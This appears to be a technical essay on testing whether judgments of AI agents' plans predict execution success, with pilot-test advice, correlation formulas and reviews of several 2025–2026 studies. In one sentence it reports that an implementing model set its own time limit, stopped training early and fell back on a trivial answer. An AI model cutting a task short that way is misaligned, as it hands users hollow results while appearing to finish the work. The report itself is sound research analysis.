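The monitor predicted failure well, ranking cases from failing runs above cases from successful ones about 94% of the time. Nearly all the harm on the search questions came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent would otherwise have succeeded right away. Undoing a single action could make the agent abandon a correct answer and search unnecessarily.

A specific correction to the plan might do less damage than these interventions, which gave the agent little idea of what was wrong, but more detail isn't always safer. Adding an explanation written by the agent's own model to the warning raised Qwen-3-8B's success from 50% to 54%, still below the 57% it achieved alone, and lowered MiniMax-M2.1's from 37% to 25%. Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks, run with and without intervention, before turning it on. The same pilot would work for human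 checkpoints and would provide the unaided runs missing from the Plover test.

Letting the agent finish and then trying again may be better than either. Vasudev and colleagues calculated that intervening only in runs that would otherwise fail would add 4 to 8 points on the search questions, while always picking the better of two complete runs would add 7 to 11. *Last Step Matters* (2026) tested working versions of these approaches on three benchmarks. Agents that restarted when they had low confidence in their finished answer were more accurate than agents that stopped to reflect during the run, and used a similar number of steps. Like trying several plans in turn, restarting works only for tasks the agent can safely start again.

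## Testing whether judgments of plans predict results

The checkpoint example used an invented figure for how often a reviewer notices a wrong plan. A team can measure the real figure by having its reviewers or model judge score a set of plans and then executing all of them. Execution is expensive, so few researchers have done this. Their results range from almost no relationship between scores and outcomes to a fairly strong one, partly because they tested differently.

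### How to run the test

1. Choose tasks like the ones the agent will get in real use, and have the planner write several plans for each. The plans should take different approaches, because five rewordings of plan B will mostly succeed or fail together.
2. Record the scores before any run, and show the judge nothing about the execution. Oota and colleagues adapted the plan-quality rubric of Jia and colleagues in this way.
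3. Run every plan, including those the judge rejected. A team that runs only approved plans never learns how many of the others would have worked.
4. Keep the executor, its settings, its time limit and the starting files the same.
5. Run each plan several times.
6. Compare each plan only with other plans for the same task.
7. Report how often the judge ranks two plans correctly, and how much the team gains by running the judge's top choice.
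8. Compare the judge with a trivial rule, such as always preferring the longer plan.

Repeated runs distinguish whether a plan can succeed from how reliably it does. *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026), a study of web agents, treats the success rate as the product of the share of tasks that succeed at least once and the success rate on those tasks. If an agent tries three tasks five times each and succeeds only twice, both times on the same task, its overall success rate is 1/3 × 2/5 = 2/15, or 13.3%. A single run of each task would usually have shown no successes or one, without showing how consistently the agent succeeds.

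Comparing plans across tasks mixes the quality of the plan with the difficulty of the task. An easy bug tends to get a short, clear plan and a quick fix. The judge's scores would then correlate with success even if the judge couldn't tell which of two plans for the same bug was better.

The gain from choosing the top plan can be put on a common scale:

$$\text{share of available gain} = \frac{V_{\text{chosen}} - V_{\text{average}}}{V_{\text{best}} - V_{\text{average}}}$$

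Choosing at random scores 0 on average, and a perfect judge scores 1. In the calendar example, a judge that chooses plan B scores −1. The team should use half of the runs to identify the best plan and the other half to measure its value, because the highest of several noisy averages is usually partly due to luck.

*AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of gain for an agent that had 24 hours on one graphics processor for each of 20 machine learning problems. At each step the agent wrote 15 candidate solutions, with plans and code, and ran one of them. On the paper's scale, 0 is the worst result any agent had achieved and 1 is the best published result.

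| How the agent chose which candidate to run | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| At random | 0.684 |
| A model read the candidates | 0.711 |
| A model read them and ran small pilot experiments | 0.729 |
| The researchers ran every candidate and took the best | 0.748 |

Reading the candidates captured about 42% of the available gain, and adding pilot experiments raised this to about 70%. The last row is only a reference point, since the researchers didn't count the time spent on discarded candidates. They did count the time spent on pilots, which slowed the agent early in each run.

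The same judge can look better or worse depending on the measure. In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models compare programs for the same machine learning task. DeepSeek-V3.2 picked the better of two programs 61.5% of the time, compared with 50.8% for a rule that preferred the more complex one. When the model ranked longer lists, it put the best program first only 31.1% of the time, and its rank correlation with the true order was about 0.23. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the model can't discriminate well among more than two programs.

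Most of that drop is a change of units. Putting the best program first is harder in a longer list, where guessing succeeds 20% of the time with five programs and 10% with ten. As for the correlation, a judge that orders a share $a$ of pairs correctly, with no ties, has a Kendall rank correlation of

$$\tau = 2a - 1$$

which is 0.23 for 61.3%, the model's accuracy on the pairs used for this comparison. Zheng and colleagues used Spearman's version, which usually comes out somewhat higher on the same data, so the model probably did rank lists a little worse than pairs.

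### Why a good judge can have a low correlation

Suppose half of a team's plans are like plan A and succeed in 60% of runs, and half are like plan B and succeed in 40%. A perfect judge gives every A a higher score than every B. If the team runs each plan $K$ times, the correlation between the scores and the measured success rates is

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}(V)}{\text{Var}(V) + \mathbb{E}[V(1-V)]/K}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.24/K}}$$

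| Runs per plan | Correlation for a perfect judge |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 0.67 |
| 50 | 0.82 |

With one run per plan, then, a correlation of 0.2 could come from a judge that never makes a mistake.

The highest correlation a judge can reach falls further when different agents execute the plans. If a stronger agent does half the runs and succeeds with 96% of A plans and 94% of B plans, the perfect judge's correlation for single runs falls from 0.20 to 0.12. If the other agent does better with B plans, the correlation could disappear, although the judge would still be right about the original agent.

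A narrow range of scores has a similar effect. If the correlation is $r$ over all plans, and the team tests only a group whose scores are spread $u$ times as widely, the correlation within that group is roughly

$$r' = \frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

Halving the spread of plan scores lowers a correlation of 0.5 between scores and results to 0.28. The spread narrows when a team tests only plans that have already passed review, or when a lenient judge gives nearly every plan the top score.

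Plans sometimes make little difference to results. *The Default Trap* (2026) gave agents plans that differed in what to look up first. On retail tasks, the plans strongly affected the first lookup by a model called Luna, but it succeeded 77.8% of the time with one plan, 75.6% with the other, and 80.0% without a plan. Even a perfect judge's scores for those two plans would have a correlation of less than 0.03 with success in single runs. Before blaming a judge for failing to tell plans apart, a team should therefore check that the plans differ in value.

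### Research proposals that people carried out

In the most thorough test of plan judgments, people carried out the plans. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, had 43 researchers each carry out one research proposal that experts had already scored. Human experts had written 19 of the proposals, and an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the other 24. All of them concerned new ways of prompting language models, for example to reduce bias or make answers more factual.

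The researchers chose their preferred topics and received a proposal at random, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. They had three months and spent 103 hours on average. They could change details of the experiments, such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Each handed in the code and a short paper, and 58 experts, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews.

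The table shows the average scores out of 10 before and after execution, and the correlation between the two across proposals.

| Measure | Human ideas, before and after | Change | AI ideas, before and after | Change | Correlation, human ideas | Correlation, AI ideas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novelty | 4.91, 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78, 4.73 | −1.05 | −0.08 | −0.02 |
| Excitement | 4.40, 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65, 3.90 | −1.76 | 0.21 | −0.32 |
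| Effectiveness | 4.83, 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00, 4.13 | −1.88 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Overall | 4.60, 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38, 3.41 | −1.98 | 0.16 | −0.09 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. Of these, effectiveness is the closest to a measured result. On the scale for the finished projects, 6 means a noticeable improvement over existing methods in some settings, 5 means mixed results, and 3 means mostly no better. Reviewers had expected the AI ideas to score about 6, but they scored about 4.

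Departures from the plan don't seem to explain this. Reviewers rated how faithfully each project followed its proposal, and the averages were 6.5 for human ideas and 6.4 for AI ideas. The researchers made about three changes per project in both groups.

#### What the reviewers could not see

Before execution, the reviewers had to guess whether a method would work, and some assumed that it would. One reviewer of an AI's idea for reducing bias wrote, "This is pretty hard to predict", and added that the idea would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded. After execution, almost all reviewers took the results into account. One gave a low score to a method called "Empathetic Cascading Networks" because it did little better than a basic prompt asking for empathy.

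Reviewers of the finished experiments also noticed flaws and omissions that dated from the proposals. They objected to unusual metrics, weak comparisons and high computing costs. One AI proposal relied on a dataset that, according to Si and colleagues, does not exist. A reviewer could have discovered this with a search, but reviewers rarely discussed experimental details until they saw the experiments carried out.

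The AI proposals were also less realistic about what someone could do in three months. Six included human evaluation that the researchers replaced with automatic grading to save time and money. One of these had received a high excitement score largely because it planned a study with native speakers, and leaving that study out weakened the finished paper. But even when Si and colleagues excluded those six, the scores of the AI ideas still fell significantly more than those of the human ideas.

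#### How much the study proves

The weak correlations are uncertain because the samples were small. For the 24 AI ideas, the measured correlation of −0.09 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.3. For the 19 human ideas, the measured correlation was 0.16, and the range is about −0.3 to 0.6. Most of the proposals also addressed different problems, so the study doesn't show how well experts could choose between two plans for the same problem.

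Regression to the mean could explain part of the larger fall for AI ideas, because a group that scores high partly by luck tends to score lower the next time. The AI ideas started 0.79 points ahead of the human ones on the overall score and finished 0.56 behind, so they fell 1.35 points more. Any luck in the initial lead inflated that difference. The lead probably wasn't all luck, because it was statistically significant on all four measures. The final deficit, however, was not significant when each idea counted once. The study is therefore good evidence that the reviewers overrated the AI ideas compared with the human ones, but weak evidence that the AI ideas were worse.

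The overall score may also have fallen because finished papers were held to a stricter standard. Human ideas lost 0.63 points on that score but hardly changed on the other three.

The results may not carry over to other kinds of research or to newer models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in 2024, and its successors may write proposals that are more realistic, more persuasive, or both. The same doubt applies to the experts' preference for plans from Goel and colleagues' trained planner.

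### Plan quality and success in household tasks

Oota and colleagues tested the relationship with AI executors. A model judge, Gemma-4-26B, scored the plans from 0 to 3 with the adapted rubric, and the researchers correlated the scores with success on 134 simulated household tasks in ALFWorld. They did this for two models, each with five ways of executing plans, and repeated it with a second set of runs. The 20 correlations ranged from −0.06 to 0.18.

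| Execution | Model | Average plan score | Success | Correlations in the two sets of runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plan as advice | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.84 | 48% | −0.02, −0.03 |
| Plan as advice | Qwen3.6-35B | 2.76 | 54% | 0.10, −0.05 |
| Predefined | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.75 | 55% | −0.03, −0.01 |
| Predefined | Qwen3.6-35B | 2.44 | 56% | 0.05, 0.10 |
| Sequential | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.84 | 64% | −0.03, −0.06 |
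| Sequential | Qwen3.6-35B | 2.66 | 68% | 0.09, −0.04 |
| Hierarchical | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.72 | 85% | −0.06, −0.04 |
| Hierarchical | Qwen3.6-35B | 2.82 | 74% | 0.14, −0.03 |
| Search | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.53 | 91% | 0.03, 0.15 |
| Search | Qwen3.6-35B | 1.94 | 79% | 0.16, 0.18 |

With 134 tasks, chance alone can easily move a correlation by 0.17 in either direction, so no single correlation is reliable evidence. But the average of all 20 correlations is only 0.03, so these scores were almost no help in predicting which tasks the agent would complete.

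Plan quality could still matter, because a narrow range of scores can hide a relationship. In nine of the ten rows, the average score was at least 2.44 out of 3. A judge that gives 84% of plans a 3 and the rest a 2, for an average of 2.84, scores 73% of all pairs as ties. The row with the lowest average, 1.94, has the highest correlations, as one would expect if the narrow range were hiding a relationship in the other rows. But this is only one row, and the result may have another cause. In search mode, the plan is a set of competing alternatives, and a rubric that penalizes redundant steps may penalize those alternatives too.

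The success measure was noisy too, because an executor could fail a task on one attempt and solve it on another. With Qwen3.6-35B, the hierarchical executor solved 71% of the tasks in one attempt, but 90% in at least one of three.

The test also compared plans for different tasks. A competent plan should get the same score whether the task is hard or easy, but the agent will succeed more often at the easy task. A more informative test would have been to run several plans for each task and see whether the agent did better with the higher-scoring ones.

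The judge also lacked an important fact in one task, the location of a tomato that the agent had to heat and put in the garbage can. The agent wrote one plan for finding the tomato in the fridge and another for finding it on the countertop, where it was. The plans were equally sensible, and nobody could have known which was right without looking.

Oota and colleagues also note that the execution mode with the highest-scoring plans did not have the highest success rate. This is weak evidence about the judge, because the executor changed along with the plans. DeepSeek's plans scored 2.84 both as advice and in sequential mode, but succeeded 48% of the time in one mode and 64% in the other. Similarly, the trip plan in He, Demartini and Gadiraju's experiment had a perfect score but almost always failed in execution.

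The only judge in these results was Gemma-4-26B, a mid-sized model. A stronger model might have used more of the scale and found more of the faults, but it still couldn't have known where the tomato was.

### Forecasting which idea will work

Other researchers have asked judges for a forecast instead of a quality score. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of methods from published AI papers and asked language models which had done better on a given set of benchmarks. After training on 6,000 older pairs, a version of GPT-4.1 that could search the literature was right on 77% of 1,585 newer pairs. Without the training, it was right on about half.

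Wen and colleagues showed the models each pair of methods in both orders and counted an answer as correct only if the model chose the same method both times. A model that guessed independently each time would score 25%, so the untrained models, which they describe as no better than guessing, may have had some ability to predict results, or at least been consistent in their choices.

They also recruited 25 experts for a harder set of 45 pairs. A majority vote of five experts was right on 22 pairs, or 49%, and the trained system was right on 29, or 64%. A difference of seven pairs is too small to show how much better the system is. The experts did about as well as guessing, though most of them had published on the topic in question and the five together spent about 45 minutes on each pair. They did especially badly when the more mathematically complex method was the worse one.

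The most realistic test used unpublished ideas from the study by Si and colleagues. The system compared each idea with the existing method it was meant to beat, and was right on 21 of 33 pairs, or 64%. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. Wen and colleagues don't say how often the new idea won. If most of the ideas failed, always picking the existing method would have worked well too.

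#### A small model trained on leaderboards

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, found that a small model can learn to predict which of two methods will do better on a benchmark. They collected 11,488 pairs of methods from public leaderboards and trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, on them. Its accuracy rose from 20% to 77%, compared with 61% for GPT-5 without this training. As in the earlier study, an answer counted only if it stayed the same when the order of the two methods was reversed.

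The trained model was right on 71% of pairs of methods whose results were about one standard deviation apart, and on about 85% of pairs that were further apart. GPT-5 did no better on the pairs that were further apart.

The training carried over to other fields only partly. On benchmarks outside language processing, such as predicting the properties of molecules, the same model got 46% right, and the best variant got 49%. Both scores are well above 25%, but too low for a team to rely on when choosing between two plans. The main test was also easier than predicting the results of future methods, because its methods came from the same years as those in the training data. A model could do well partly by learning which families of methods performed best at the time.

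#### Predicting how much an idea will help

Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked current frontier models to predict the size of the effect as well. Three models proposed 288 ideas for changing working programs for eight machine learning tasks and then implemented them, and 269 of the ideas gave usable results. Five models predicted the score that each idea would produce. They saw the task, the existing code and its score, the idea, and the exact changes to the code.

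To put the tasks on one scale, the researchers divided each change in score by $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the changes on that task. $R^2$, the square of the correlation, is the share of the variation in the predictions that the actual results account for.

| Forecaster | $R^2$ | Right direction | Slope | Expected share of the best idea's gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | 0.61 | 70% |
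| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 0.57 | 64% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 0.56 | 62% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | 0.25 | 42% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 0.21 | 36% |

The last column follows from a short argument. Suppose forecasts and results both follow bell curves, with correlation $\rho = \sqrt{R^2}$. Measured from the average idea, each result is then

$$y = \rho\,\sigma z + \text{noise}$$

where $z$ is the forecast in standard deviations. The noise is unrelated to the forecast and averages zero. Among $N$ ideas, the highest $z$ is on average some number $e_N$, which is about 1.63 for 12 ideas. Running the idea with the highest forecast therefore gains $\rho\,\sigma e_N$ on average. The idea that actually turns out best gains $\sigma e_N$, so the ratio is

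$$\frac{\rho\,\sigma e_N}{\sigma e_N} = \rho = \sqrt{0.49} = 0.70$$

With 12 ideas, Opus 5.5's choice would gain about 1.14 standard deviations, compared with 1.63 for the best idea. So a forecaster that misses half the variation can still be useful.

The advantage in everyday work is probably smaller. For half of the ideas, the researchers asked the models for plausible changes that would make the score worse. They hid this from the forecasters, but it made the results more spread out than those of an agent that always tries to improve the score. If the spread were half as wide and the forecasting errors stayed the same, the range formula would reduce the correlation from 0.70 to 0.44, and the expected share of the best gain would fall with it. Running each idea only once had the opposite effect, because some of the best idea's gain was luck that no forecaster could have predicted.

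Accuracy also varied from task to task. Opus 5.5's predictions had an $R^2$ of 0.94 for classifying toxic comments and 0.39 for identifying dog breeds. On the dog task, GPT-6 Astra had proposed a stronger penalty on large weights as a change that would lower the score. Opus 5.5 predicted a fall of 1.29 standard deviations, but the score rose by 1.00.

Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate large changes, because the slope of predicted against actual changes is below 1. But even an ideal forecaster would have a slope below 1 if it lacked some of the information, because it would make cautious predictions. A team choosing ideas needs the reverse slope, of actual against predicted changes. Dividing $R^2$ by the published slope gives about 0.80 for Opus 5.5 and between 0.62 and 0.72 for the others, so by this measure all five models overstate the changes they predict.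 When Opus 5.5 predicts an improvement of one standard deviation, for example, the team should expect about 0.8 standard deviations.

#### Different implementers

A forecast about an idea is useful only if the result doesn't depend heavily on who implements it. To check this, Bansal and colleagues had Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 each implement the same 66 ideas. The two models' results were within a quarter of a standard deviation of each other for 58 of the ideas, including 25 for which they were identical.

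This is encouraging, but many ideas in the main dataset changed the score by less than a quarter of a standard deviation, and two implementations of an idea that does almost nothing will agree anyway. When implementations disagreed, it was sometimes because the idea left a choice open, such as which extra data to add, so the two models in effect ran different experiments. In other cases, a model set its own time limit, stopped the training early and fell back on a trivial answer.

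The ideas were also unusually easy to hand over, because the prompt required a single change, specific enough for another engineer to implement without seeing the conversation. By contrast, two coding agents could easily implement plan B in very different ways.

### What may separate the weak results from the stronger ones

| Study | Question | What the judge saw | Range of plans or ideas | Judge |
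| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Si and colleagues | How good is this proposal? | A research proposal | Ordinary proposals on many problems | Human experts |
| Oota and colleagues | Is this a good strategy? | A short plan and the available tools | Mostly high-scoring plans | One mid-sized model |
| Wen and colleagues | Which method will win? | Two detailed summaries | Published methods, without ties | A trained model, and experts |
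| Mule and colleagues | Which method will win on this benchmark? | Two detailed summaries | Leaderboard entries with clear gaps | Trained and untrained models |
| Bansal and colleagues | What will the score be? | The idea and the code | Good and deliberately bad ideas | Five frontier models |

These studies differ in so many ways that comparing their results can't show which difference matters most. Some varied one factor at a time, which gives better evidence.

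Information about the task seems to help. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, accuracy was 56.7% when the model was given only the task description and the code. Adding a written report on the data, which included facts such as one class being very rare, raised accuracy to 61.3%. An unrelated report made almost no difference, so the benefit came from the facts rather than the extra text. The three strongest models in Bansal and colleagues' study also predicted less well without the code changes, though most of these differences were within the margin of error. A judge of plan B might therefore do better with a log of the date at several points in the program than with a longer version of the plan.

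The leaderboard results show that the spread of outcomes matters too. Many published accuracy figures leave out the hardest cases. Wen and colleagues dropped ties, Zheng and colleagues dropped ambiguous pairs, and Foster and colleagues dropped near-ties from the test they used to develop their judge. A planner that writes five similar plans produces such cases. Mistakes between near-equal plans do little harm if a team is only choosing one plan to run.

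Accuracy depended heavily on the judge, even when the question stayed the same. Training raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from about 50% to 77%, and the $R^2$ of the five frontier models ranged from 0.13 to 0.49 on the same ideas. More reasoning helped only the three strongest models. Human expertise did not guarantee accuracy, although Wen and colleagues' experts had less than ten minutes for each pair and could not run anything.

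The effect of the question the judge is asked is the least certain. An expert who rates a proposal as exciting may be right about how important it would be if it worked, without knowing whether it will work. Asking for a forecast at least makes the judge consider failure. To isolate this effect, a team could have one judge assess the same plans twice, first scoring each from 0 to 3, then estimating the chance that a named agent passes the tests with that plan. The team could then run every plan and check whether the scores or the estimates ranked the plans more accurately. No published study seems to have done this.
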